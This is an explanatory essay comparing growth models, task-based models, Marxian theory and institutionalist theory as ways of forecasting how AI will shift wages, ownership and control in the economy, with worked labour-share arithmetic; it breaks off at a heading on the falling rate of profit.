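# Marxian and institutionalist frameworks for forecasting how AI shifts economic power

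## Which theories are being compared, and what is economic power?

Marxian and institutionalist theories of technology try to explain how new machines change the distribution of power in an economy, meaning who owns, who bargains from strength and who makes the rules. Most economists instead forecast the effects of a new technology with growth models, which they designed mainly to explain output. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived an old argument between these traditions because it may take over much of the work people now do for pay. If it does, the distribution of power will depend on who receives the income that used to be paid as wages, who owns the machines, and who writes the laws on tax, competition and employment.

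In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two ways AI's economic gains could be distributed (Barr, 2026). In one scenario, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity, start-ups use tools as good as those of the giants, and the gains spread widely. In the other, a few AI firms dominate, the returns go mainly to their owners, and everyone with poorer access falls steadily further behind. Barr declined to say which is more likely. A forecast of total output would not settle the question, since output could rise a good deal in both.

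The comparison between AI and earlier machines depends on the idea of a general-purpose technology. Economists use this term for an innovation that is used across many industries, keeps improving, and tends to make other innovations possible or more valuable (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026, *AI and the Economy*). Steam engines, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Most of electricity's economic benefit came from the factories and homes that used it, not from the electricity industry itself, and firms needed years or decades to reorganise around it. If AI belongs in the same class, its effects on income and power will also appear across the whole economy, probably with a delay, and the history of steam and electricity can be used as evidence.

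### Four families of theory

A standard growth model starts from an aggregate production function, a formula that relates an economy's inputs of labour and capital to its total output. A multiplier in the formula, total factor productivity, measures how well the economy uses those inputs. AI can enter as additional capital, as higher productivity, or as both. The modeller takes property law and political institutions as given and usually assumes that competition pays labour and capital roughly what the last unit of each adds to output. Economists use the model to explain growth, output per worker and average wages. It also gives the split of income between labour and capital, but it rarely shows who owns the capital, because the simplest versions have a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital.

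Marxian theory tries to explain property, the state and the legal order, which growth models take as given. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx began with the productive forces, meaning tools, machines, knowledge and labour power. He argued that each stage of their development has corresponding relations of production, or patterns of effective control over the means of production and over other people's labour. Law and politics rest on these relations, and when the relations begin to hold back the productive forces, an era of social revolution begins. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose reconstruction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, pointed out that this argument presupposes a tendency for productive power to grow over time.

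Institutional economists focus on the rules that shape an economy. The older school, from Thorstein Veblen and John R. Commons in the early twentieth century to John Kenneth Galbraith in the middle of it, studied how business habits, courts, large corporations and unions decide who gets what. Galbraith used the phrase "countervailing power" for the organised strength that limits what the powerful can take. The newer school uses the formal methods of mainstream economics. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) defines institutions broadly, as the economic arrangements that shape incentives and opportunities and the political arrangements that distribute and constrain power. The definition covers how a law is enforced as well as how it is worded. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson, starts from a society's inherited political institutions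 and its current distribution of resources. From these he derives who holds power, which economic rules they choose, how the economy performs, and what resources and institutions the next generation inherits.

Task-based models stand between the growth model and the other two. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, which for a shirt run from design and spinning to accounting and sales. People or machines do each task, and automation lets machines take over some that people did before. A standard production function does not represent this well, because an industrial robot lets capital weld rather than making welders or existing machines better at what they already did. The model takes the state of technology as given and explains how the demand for labour and labour's share of income change as tasks move to machines and new tasks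 for people appear. It leaves out bargaining. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate the total wage bill and say that its division between higher wages and more jobs depends on labour supply and on market imperfections that they do not model explicitly.

The families overlap, and one economist appears in two of these descriptions. A researcher can add unions to a growth model or write a Marxian argument in equations. The families differ most in what they hold constant while the technology changes.

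### Three dimensions of economic power

"Economic power" is a vague term, and a theory about it can't be tested if its defenders can decide afterwards what they meant. Three parts of it can be measured well enough to compare with predictions: the split of income between workers and owners, the concentration of ownership, and control over work and the rules of the economy. Mainstream economists make a similar distinction. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists economic growth, income distribution and decision-making power as three of nine grand challenges.

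The usual measure of the income split is the labour share, the part of income from production that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest is the capital share, although historians of older economies count land rent separately.

Ownership has two common measures. One is the share of all wealth held by the richest households, such as the top tenth or the top thousandth. The Federal Reserve publishes such figures for the United States in its Distributional Financial Accounts. The other is the share of an industry's sales or assets held by its largest few firms. These can disagree, since millions of small savers may own shares in a monopoly. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) distinguishes two ways capital can consolidate. The pools of money can get larger, or fewer people (or AI agents) can decide what a given pool does.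 Both measures can miss this distinction, and a wealth survey records who owns the money but provides little information about who directs it.

Control is the hardest of the three to measure. Inside the workplace, researchers can count how many workers a union or collective agreement covers, and survey workers on who sets their hours, pace and methods. They now need to examine software too, because algorithms take part in hiring, pricing and granting credit. For control over the rules, Acemoglu distinguishes de jure power, which comes from the constitution and voting laws, from de facto power, which comes from money, organisation, the ability to sway legislators or the threat of unrest. Voting rights are fairly easy to record. Proxies for de facto power include lobbying and campaign spending, but these don't show what a group got for its money. Acemoglu's summary measure of institutions is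 the World Bank's Rule of Law index, which combines many indicators of how far law restrains arbitrary power, though he concedes that all such broad measures are open to criticism.

The three dimensions need not move together. If a public fund owned the machines and paid every citizen a dividend, the labour share could collapse while ownership became more equal. They do interact, however. If wages fell from 60 to 20 percent of all income, the share distributed according to ownership would rise from 40 to 80 percent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. Wages would then gradually stop being the main way of distributing income, and without redistribution the gains would probably go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres.

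### The arithmetic of the labour share

The official American calculation is simple. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity Measures* divides the pay and benefits of workers in a sector by the value of the sector's output, both in current dollars. Total pay is pay per hour times hours, and the value of output is its price times its quantity. Dividing top and bottom by hours and by the price gives a more useful form:

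labour share = (pay per hour ÷ price of output) ÷ (output per hour)

The labour share falls whenever hourly pay, deflated by the price of output, grows more slowly than output per hour. For small changes, the share's growth rate is roughly the growth rate of deflated hourly pay minus that of output per hour.

| | Start | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 50 units | 60 units | +20% |
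| Price of a unit | $1.00 | $1.10 | +10% |
| Value of all output | $5,000 | $6,600 | +32% |
| Pay per hour | $30.00 | $36.30 | +21% |
| Pay per hour, in units of output | 30 | 33 | +10% |
| Total pay | $3,000 | $3,630 | +21% |
| Labour share | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

No one in this economy has had a pay cut. An hour's pay now buys a tenth more of the economy's output, but workers produce a fifth more per hour, so the labour share has fallen by five points. A falling labour share is therefore compatible with rising living standards, and "workers are losing ground" can mean either that their living standards are falling or that their share of output is.

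The price index matters as well, because workers spend their pay on things like groceries and rent, not on the average product of the economy. Suppose that consumer prices rose by 21 percent over the same ten years. Pay would then buy what it bought at the start, and a chart of productivity against real pay would show a gap of 20 percent, but the labour share would still be 55 percent. Only about half of that gap comes from the income split, and the rest comes from consumer prices rising faster than the price of output. Michael Giandrea and Shawn Sprague, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* (2017), found that the difference in price indexes accounted for virtually all of the American gap between productivity and pay from the early 1970s to about 2000. The falling labour share accounted for a larger part only after that.

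One weakness of the definition, Giandrea and Sprague note, is that it counts a chief executive's pay together with a cleaner's, so the labor share can hold steady while inequality among workers soars. Self-employed income is also hard to classify because it mixes a wage with a return on the person's own equipment. The bureau assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees, which for 17 quarters in the 1980s implied a negative return on their capital. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, in a 2013 study that Giandrea and Sprague cite, traced about a third of the measured decline in the American labor share to this assumption.

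The part of output that doesn't go to labour includes profit, interest, rent, taxes on production and depreciation, which is the cost of replacing equipment that wears out. Depreciation matters especially for AI because computer chips go out of date quickly. If an economy replaces many chips every few years, labour's share of gross output can fall while owners' net income barely changes. Some researchers therefore subtract depreciation before calculating labour's share, and Giandrea and Sprague suggest that this net measure is better for studying how workers share in what is available to consume.

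### Why the choice of theory matters

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1939 that the stability of labour's share of income was "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. Economists came to expect a good theory of growth to reproduce it. While the share was constant, workers' total income grew as fast as output, so forecasts could leave out distribution with little loss. The share has declined in recent decades, so a forecast of output growth no longer also serves as a forecast of growth in workers' income.

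Two forecasters could agree that AI will raise an economy's output from 100 to 120 and still disagree about who gains. If workers start with 60 and owners with 40, a growth model with a constant labour share predicts that workers will end with 72 and owners with 48. A task-based model in which machines take over enough tasks to cut labour's share to 50 percent predicts 60 for each, so workers gain nothing and owners' income rises by half. Output of 120 would fit both forecasts, so GDP alone could not show which was right about incomes.

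An institutional economist would add to the second case that owners whose income has risen by half have more to spend on shaping the next set of rules. In Acemoglu's framework, such entrenchment is possible but not inevitable. Markus' Academy, in *Power and Progress*, summarises a lecture in which Acemoglu attacked the assumption of a "productivity bandwagon", the belief that more productive firms will compete for workers and so automatically raise wages. For Acemoglu, shared gains depend on technology that makes workers more productive and institutions that support sharing. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly concludes that, depending on institutions, the same technical improvement can bring higher output together with weaker job security, more concentration and a lower labour share.

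Growth economists can fairly reply that their models leave ownership out to keep the mathematics tractable, and that nothing stops them from putting it back. The same 2026 work cites Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, who in 2022 modelled an economy in which automation raises the returns to wealth while wages at the bottom stagnate, even as productivity rises. A broader theory can also more easily be vague, and a prediction that power will shift "unless institutions prevent it" is hard to prove wrong without agreed scoring rules.

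The difference matters to a finance ministry because a flat tax on wages would raise a fifth more money in the first forecaster's economy and no extra money in the second's.

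## What do standard growth models predict, and what do they leave out?

The forecaster who expected workers to keep 60 percent of a larger output was relying on two standard tools. One is the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In this model, people save a fixed fraction of output and invest it in new capital, while a fixed fraction of existing capital wears out each year. Each extra machine per worker adds less to output than the one before, so saving alone can't raise living standards forever, and eventually all of the saving goes into replacing worn-out machines. After that, output per worker grows only if technology improves, and capital grows at the same rate as output. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital a year and grows by 3 percent a year will end up with capital worth two and a half years of output (0.20 ÷ (0.05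 + 0.03) = 2.5).

The other tool is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas proposed in 1928. With a labour share of 60 percent it reads:

output = A × capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

In the Cobb-Douglas formula Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, Y is output, K is capital such as machines, L is hours of labour, and A is total factor productivity. Under this formula, 1 percent more labour always raises output by about 0.6 percent. If competition sets the hourly wage equal to what the last hour of work adds to output, the wage is 0.6 times output per hour, and total wages are 60 percent of output. With labour unchanged, doubling the machines raises both output and wages by 32 percent, since 2^0.4 is 1.32, and raising A by half raises both by half. Labour's share of output stays at 60 percent in either case because the exponent on labour fixes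 it.

Economists liked this result because it agreed with the evidence they had. In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed some "stylised facts", broad regularities that a growth theory ought to explain. Output and capital per worker grow steadily, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of income going to labour and capital stay roughly constant. Solow's long-run path reproduces all of these. On that path the shares hold steady even without Cobb-Douglas, provided technology improves only by making labour more productive. With Cobb-Douglas, they hold steady in every year and under every kind of technical change, so a forecaster who puts AI into such a model has assumed constant income shares before looking at any data on AI.

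### When machines replace workers more easily

To let the shares move, economists use a more general function with a constant elasticity of substitution, written s here. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 1.5 percent more machines per worker, s is 1.5. Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which s equals 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the standard formulas for the two shares, and dividing one by the other gives:

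capital share ÷ labour share = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((s − 1)/s)

Effective capital counts a machine that does twice the work as two machines. Suppose the split starts at 40/60, a ratio of 0.667, and effective capital per worker rises fourfold while nothing else changes.

| s | Exponent | New ratio | Capital share | Output per worker | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.265 | 21% | +51% | +99% |
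| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 40% | +74% | +74% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.058 | 51% | +88% | +53% |

Pay rises in all three economies, and most where machines are worst at replacing people. With s at 0.6, the owners together earn about a fifth less than before, although they have four times as much capital. With s at 1.5, workers are better off but get less than half of the output.

Most estimates put s below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that argues for an average of 0.3 and recent studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years to 3.0 percent. As computing became more abundant, its price fell so much that total payments for it shrank as a share of income.

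AI may be changing that. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, pointed out that an H100, a popular AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although newer chips were better and the world had far more computing power. This is only one price over three years, and the increase may reflect a temporary shortage. But all the historical estimates of s come from machines that needed people at some stage of production, so they may be a poor guide to machines that can work without them.

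### Growth models of advanced AI

A single s for the whole economy crudely describes a technology that may replace translators long before it replaces electricians. Growth economists who study advanced AI therefore borrow the structure of the task-based models, but they still take competition and property as given.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019) sets out an influential growth model. Its key assumption is that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones people still do become bottlenecks. Automation raises capital's share of income by moving tasks to machines, but as machines multiply, what they make gets cheaper, which lowers that share. If these two effects balance, automation can continue for a very long time without much change in the labour and capital shares, which would explain how Kaldor's facts survived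 so much mechanisation. If AI automates all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas, no bottleneck remains, and growth can become explosive.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify this argument. They call the bottlenecks "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, and if machines could do everything software now does in unlimited quantity, GDP would rise by less than 1 percent. If they could do the same for cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 18 percent.

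In their model, the split of income between labour and capital depends on what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share goes to 100 percent. If people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, it goes to zero, because machine output becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes on the human part. If the human tasks dwindle but never vanish, capital's share settles at about 36 percent. In the version that continues historical patterns, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so a forecaster couldn't tell from growth data which case was coming.

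The numbers behind this are sensitive to the estimated rate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti measured that rate by using OpenAI's Deep Research tool to assess, decade by decade, which tasks machines had taken over. When they halve the resulting rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, focus on how wages change as machines master increasingly complex tasks, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform every task people can. Automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while new capital pushes wages up by making that work more valuable. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse.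 They can fall well before that if automation outpaces investment, and a shortage of resources that cannot be reproduced may worsen the decline.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens after AGI arrives. Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the task-based model, makes two assumptions: computers can do any kind of work at some finite cost in computing power ("compute"), and the supply of compute grows without limit. He then separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which growth cannot do without, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or (he suggests) academic economics, which it can. Machines eventually take on all of the bottleneck work. If all work is of that kind, output becomes a simple sum:

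output = constant × (compute + human work, measured in the compute it would take to replace it)

Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute. If computers supply another 100 units, workers get half of all income, and if computers supply 9,900, workers get 1 percent. Workers earn the same amount in both cases because an hour of work still saves the same amount of compute, but their pay no longer grows with the economy.

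Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could wall themselves off, produce as they used to, and earn more. The argument fails if production also needs something scarce, like land, because the walled-off workers would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Even if total wages hold up, pay in a particular occupation can still fall. If compute is plentiful and only a lack of better algorithms limits automation, pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines learn the last task that only people with that skill could do, whereas if compute is scarce, pay adjusts gradually.

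### Trammell and Patel on inequality

These models divide income between labour and capital but leave out who owns the capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) addresses ownership, starting from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. For his mechanism to widen income gaps, capital's share of income must not fall as capital accumulates, which requires machines to replace workers easily. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that, at least in the United States, machines don't replace workers that easily. They compare capitalists to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs another well gets richer, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and their combined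 income falls.

Once robots can do the work and build more robots, adding machines no longer raises demand for workers. That demand used to limit capital's share of income, so without it the share rises toward 100 percent. People's incomes then depend on what they own. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, so if everybody owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

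Rich and poor Americans hold different kinds of wealth, though. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which benefit little from automation. They own 1 percent of publicly traded shares, while the richest 1 percent own 54 percent. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest a Gini of, say, 0.95, compared with a record of 0.63 for a country's income, in South Africa in 2014. Their figure assumes that everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. If the rich save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, as they have historically, the gap keeps widening. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, or on the income from it, is "essentially the only way" to stop this.

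Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. As long as human work is worth something, the share can approach 100 percent only if capital outgrows that work without limit. Every new machine would always have to earn more than its depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date quickly, so if depreciation is 30 percent a year and savers require 3 percent, the return must always exceed 33 percent. If it ever drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital at 70 or 80 percent of income. How hard this condition is to meet depends on how quickly robots can copy themselves, and a robot workforce that could double in a year would meet it. Even a capital share of 80 percent would make incomes far more unequal.

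Albrecht also objects to the tax. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they respond to a capital tax by building less capital until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Wages then fall because workers have fewer machines to work with. International coordination can stop capital from moving abroad, but it can't prevent this fall in saving. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but still favour it. They also concede in a footnote that a consumption tax could even out what people have left after tax, though not what they own. Albrecht's point is strongest for the decades in which most people still live on wages. Even for those decades, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites Bastani and Waldenström's argument that a growing capital share should shift taxation from labour towards capital.

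Another reply is that people will keep wanting some things from other people. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. In an experiment he described to Patel, buyers valued a one-off art print much more when a person had made it than when an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped a lot and the price of the AI print didn't change. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) shows that even a mild taste for human performers could push the labour share towards 100 percent. Machines can multiply without limit, but there is at most one worker per person. If people tire of machine-made goods so quickly that the price more than halves whenever the quantity doubles, they will spend a shrinking share of their income on them. Growth models usually miss this because they lump all goods together as "output".

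He still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because inventors will keep finding new machine-made goods, rival armies may absorb almost any amount of capital in trying to outspend each other, and an evening with a human singer takes time away from other entertainment. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses and yoghurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers.

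### Bargaining, ownership and politics

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave implicit, including that everyone will respect private property forever, however much of it a few people own. That is a political forecast, and growth models can't test it because they leave out politics. Imas said of the formal work he and Trammell do, "We don't have any political economy in any of our models." Trammell and Patel do discuss politics in prose. They consider the argument that industrial workers won the vote because the economy needed them, and could lose it when the economy no longer does. They respond that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which may stay widespread. A critic commenting on the essay objected that engineered viruses, their example, threaten people more than they threaten a state run on machines, and would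 give that state a reason to want fewer people around.

These models also leave out bargaining. Restrepo, like Jones and Tonetti, assumes competitive markets in which everyone earns what they add to output. If firms instead have enough market power to charge 20 percent above marginal cost, workers who would get 60 percent of output under competition get 50 percent (0.60 ÷ 1.2). That is nearly the same fall as in the last row of the table above, which required effective capital per worker to quadruple. An economist who saw only the labour share couldn't tell market power from growth in effective capital, though the first calls for competition policy and the second perhaps for a capital tax.

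*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) goes further and treats distribution as part of how an economy produces, so the same technical system has a different value depending on who owns it and who can bargain over it. Growth modellers can add such features. Korinek and Stiglitz added unemployment and monopoly-like profits in 2019, and Robert Allen's growth model of the British Industrial Revolution covers a period when the labour share fell.

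Growth economists also defend leaving things out. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for getting striking predictions from a "parsimonious and general" production function. Because he states his two assumptions openly, a critic can say which one is wrong and work out what changes, as Trammell did with the assumption of a single kind of output. Each variable a modeller adds, such as a markup or a measure of union strength, is another number to guess, and a model with enough of them can reproduce almost any labour share after the fact.

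## What does Marx's theory predict when machines improve?

Marx made fairly definite forecasts about wages, unemployment, the size of firms and the return on capital. Most of his testable claims about machines come from his theory of capitalism, which covers decades. His theory of history covers centuries and deals with the kinds of property a given technology can support.

### Forces, relations and fetters

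In the 1859 Preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, Marx wrote that relations of production help the productive forces grow for a time and then "turn into their fetters". For example, a craft guild's limit on how many apprentices a master may hire may protect skills in a town of small workshops, but it blocks anyone who wants to open a factory. Marx added that no social order disappears until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. He gave no way to tell when that point has come, so a defender of the theory can explain any survival of capitalism by saying it still has room to grow.

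In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), G. A. Cohen stated the theory precisely enough to criticize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022), people often date analytical Marxism, the school that applied analytic philosophy and mainstream social science to Marx's ideas, from this book. Cohen started from the "development thesis", that productive power tends to grow. He reasoned that people face scarcity, are clever enough to invent better tools, and are rational enough to keep them.

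Cohen then had to deal with an apparent circularity. Marx held that the productive forces explain the relations of production, yet he also credited capitalist relations with making the forces grow. Cohen answered with functional explanation, in which a thing exists because of its effects. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, and a society likewise has its particular property relations because they suit the growth of its productive forces. In a sentence that the socialist website Left Voice quotes, he wrote that the economic structure "has the function of developing the productive forces", while law and politics stabilise the economic structure.

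On this reading, if AI makes the existing pattern of ownership wasteful, ownership will eventually change. A possible small example of a fetter is an owner charging more than most people can afford for an AI model that could serve another user at almost no cost.

Jon Elster, another analytical Marxist, objected that Cohen's theory of history has no mechanism comparable to natural selection. Natural selection removes birds with heavy bones, but no similar process reliably removes societies with wasteful property laws. Elster wanted explanations based on individuals' choices. Game theory shows how those choices can prevent change even when all workers would gain from new property relations, because each may prefer to let the others take the risks of a revolution. Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did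 before Darwin. That seems right as philosophy, but a forecaster without a mechanism can't say how long the change will take. The lack of a mechanism is also a problem for Cohen's view of inevitability. According to Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022), he held that if socialism is inevitable, it is because of what rational people are bound to do.

The historian Robert Brenner, also a Marxist, attacked the development thesis itself. In medieval Europe, peasants held land and lords took part of the harvest by force. Peasants could feed themselves without competing in a market, and a lord who wanted more income usually did better by taking more from his tenants than by investing in new methods. Brenner argued that sustained growth began only where people had to sell competitively to keep their land, as English tenant farmers did. He also noted that after the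 Black Death, population collapsed across Europe, but serfdom declined in the west and tightened in the east, depending largely on the relative strength of lords and peasants.

The disagreement between Cohen and Brenner about the Middle Ages also matters for forecasting AI. If Cohen is right, the same technology should push different countries towards similar forms of ownership in the long run. If Brenner is right, countries with the same chips and models can end up with very different owners, so a forecaster should look first at who held power before AI arrived.

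### From competition to the reserve army

Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that employers introduce machinery to make goods cheaper and to lengthen the part of the day that employees work without pay. Suppose a woman works ten hours a day, and the goods her wage buys take five hours to make. She works five hours for herself and five for her employer. If machines halve the labour needed to make those goods, her employer can cover the same goods with two and a half hours of her work and keep the product of the other seven and a half. Her standard of living stays the same, but the labour share falls from 50 to 25 percent.

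Competition can produce this outcome without any employer planning it. A mill owner who mechanises first can undercut rivals and still earn more than they do, until they buy the same machines or go bankrupt. As mechanisation spreads, firms spend a larger share of their capital on machines and materials, which Marx called constant capital, and a smaller share on wages, which he called variable capital. The ratio of constant to variable capital is roughly what he called the organic composition of capital.

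If wages fall from 20 to 10 out of every 100 invested, total capital must double from 100 to 200 to keep the wage bill at 20. If capital grows only to 150, the wage bill drops to 15. Marx makes the same calculation in *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, with wages falling from a half to a quarter of capital.

Marx also gave an example in which workers gain. A capital of £6,000, half of it spent on wages, triples to £18,000 while the part spent on wages shrinks to a fifth, so total wages rise from £3,000 to £3,600. The demand for labour therefore depends on whether capital grows fast enough to offset the shrinking share spent on wages as machinery spreads. Marx expected that it often would not, partly because firms install better machines whenever the old ones wear out.

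The share of capital spent on wages differs from the labour share, which is the share of income that goes to workers. If workers paid 20 add value of 40 to materials and machinery worth 80, wages are 20% of capital and 50% of income. If workers paid 10 add value of 20 to materials and machinery worth 90, wages are only 10% of capital but still 50% of income. The labour share falls only if employers also get more unpaid work per hour of paid work, as in the example of the ten-hour day.

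Workers who lose their jobs to machines join what Marx called the reserve army of labour, which includes everyone who is unemployed or only partly employed. He described factory workers whom employers lay off and rehire, farm workers about to move to town, and people with very irregular work, such as those sewing at home. The reserve army holds wages down in ordinary times and limits workers' demands in booms. Fear of replacement also makes people with jobs accept longer hours, which leaves less work for everyone else.

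Marx's best illustration is from the farms of southern England. In the 1850s, war, railways and factories drew labourers away, and weekly pay in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. The farmers brought in more machinery and soon had too many labourers again. For Marx, this showed that wages can't rise for long, because a rise leads employers to mechanise, which ends the rise.

Marx's theory predicts that machines will keep replenishing the "reserve army" of unemployed and underemployed workers, which doesn't require unemployment to rise without limit. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, a comparison of Marx with the earlier economist David Ricardo, concludes that Ricardo took mass technological unemployment seriously and that Marx thought it impossible under capitalism, even with technology like AI. Marx's own writing is less clear-cut, since he also wrote that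 the reserve army grows along with social wealth. Because he included the underemployed, a steady official unemployment rate couldn't refute him, and a fair test would also need to count short hours and casual work.

### Machines, strikes and skill

Marx also believed that employers use machines to win disputes with workers. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) quotes him calling machinery "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes", and he thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 for that purpose. This would explain why particular machines are invented, which the simplest growth models do not. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel extended the argument, linking the first industrial machinery to British workers' struggle for a shorter day, scientific management to the strength of craft unions, and post-war automation to unions of assembly-line workers.

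If they are right, automation should come first where workers are well organised. Ordinary price theory predicts nearly the same thing, because organised workers are usually expensive. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare workplaces with similar wages but different levels of unionisation. If the more unionised ones automated sooner, that would support the first explanation.

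The most influential Marxist account of skill is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith. His deskilling thesis is that managers break up skilled work, keep the planning for themselves, and leave employees with simple steps that are easy to supervise. One motive is cost, which he traced to the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Suppose an eight-hour job contains one hour that requires a worker paid $60 an hour and seven hours that a worker paid $15 an hour could do. The employer pays $480 if the skilled worker does the whole job, but $165 if the two workers split it. The other motive is control, because a worker who alone knows how to do the job can bargain over it.

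The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli applies this tradition to AI. He argues that managers usually divide a job into steps and measure them first, and engineers then build a machine that copies the division, rather than inventing one from pure science and looking for a use. Babbage designed a calculating engine on this principle, after a French project that had split the computation of logarithm tables among many clerks. Pasquinelli thinks machine learning does the same for society. A large model learns patterns from everyone's writing, images and recorded tasks, and its owner sells them back as automation of small tasks. In his view, AI is a codified division of labour, and its owners have a monopoly on something that everyone helped to make.

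This explains well why text and code were such early targets, since people had already written down so much of both. It is less useful for forecasting who will lose, because the same model can let a novice do an expert's work, which weakens the expert, or let an expert manage without assistants. Pasquinelli also suggests that AI may limit its own progress, because models deteriorate when they learn mainly from other models' output. So far, developers have kept improving their models despite the amount of AI-written text online.

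Other Marxists disagree about how much power technical workers have. Some Italian theorists held that knowledge workers were becoming independent of employers because their most important tool was in their own heads. James Steinhoff, in *Automation and Autonomy* (2021), argued the opposite from a study of the AI industry, where companies were automating even the work of machine-learning specialists. Nick Dyer-Witheford had earlier described a "cyber-proletariat", from miners to call-centre staff, whose insecure work the digital economy depends on. Both expect AI to extend the reserve army into skilled occupations. That would be a serious change, because people displaced by earlier machines usually moved into those occupations.

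### Concentration and centralisation

Marx distinguished two ways that large firms grow. Concentration occurs when a firm reinvests its profits, and across the whole economy it can go no faster than the growth of wealth. Centralisation occurs when firms merge or ruin one another, so it can happen even in an economy that isn't growing. Competition drives centralisation because large firms usually produce more cheaply, and credit speeds it up by gathering scattered savings into a few hands. Marx wrote that the world would still have no railways if it had waited for individual capitalists to save enough to build them. Joint-stock companies raised the money at once. In his account, centralisation would reach its limit when one person or company owned all of a society's capital.

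Marx's evidence was weaker than his theory. He used British income-tax figures. In 1864, the 91 people in the top bracket had 9.1 percent of taxed business profits, and a year later the 107 people in it had 10.5 percent. The share rose partly because more people had reached the bracket. The total number of taxpayers on such profits also rose, from 308,416 to 332,431, which doesn't suggest that small businesses were disappearing.

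Marx's argument fits AI best where he says that the minimum capital needed to enter a business rises over time. Scott Timcke, a political economist in Johannesburg, gives some figures in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026). Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost about $100 million three years later. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent the year before. Universities couldn't afford to keep up. But even if starting a laboratory is expensive, the firms that use its models could still have low prices and plenty of competition, so these figures alone can't show that ownership of the wider economy will centralise.

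### The falling rate of profit

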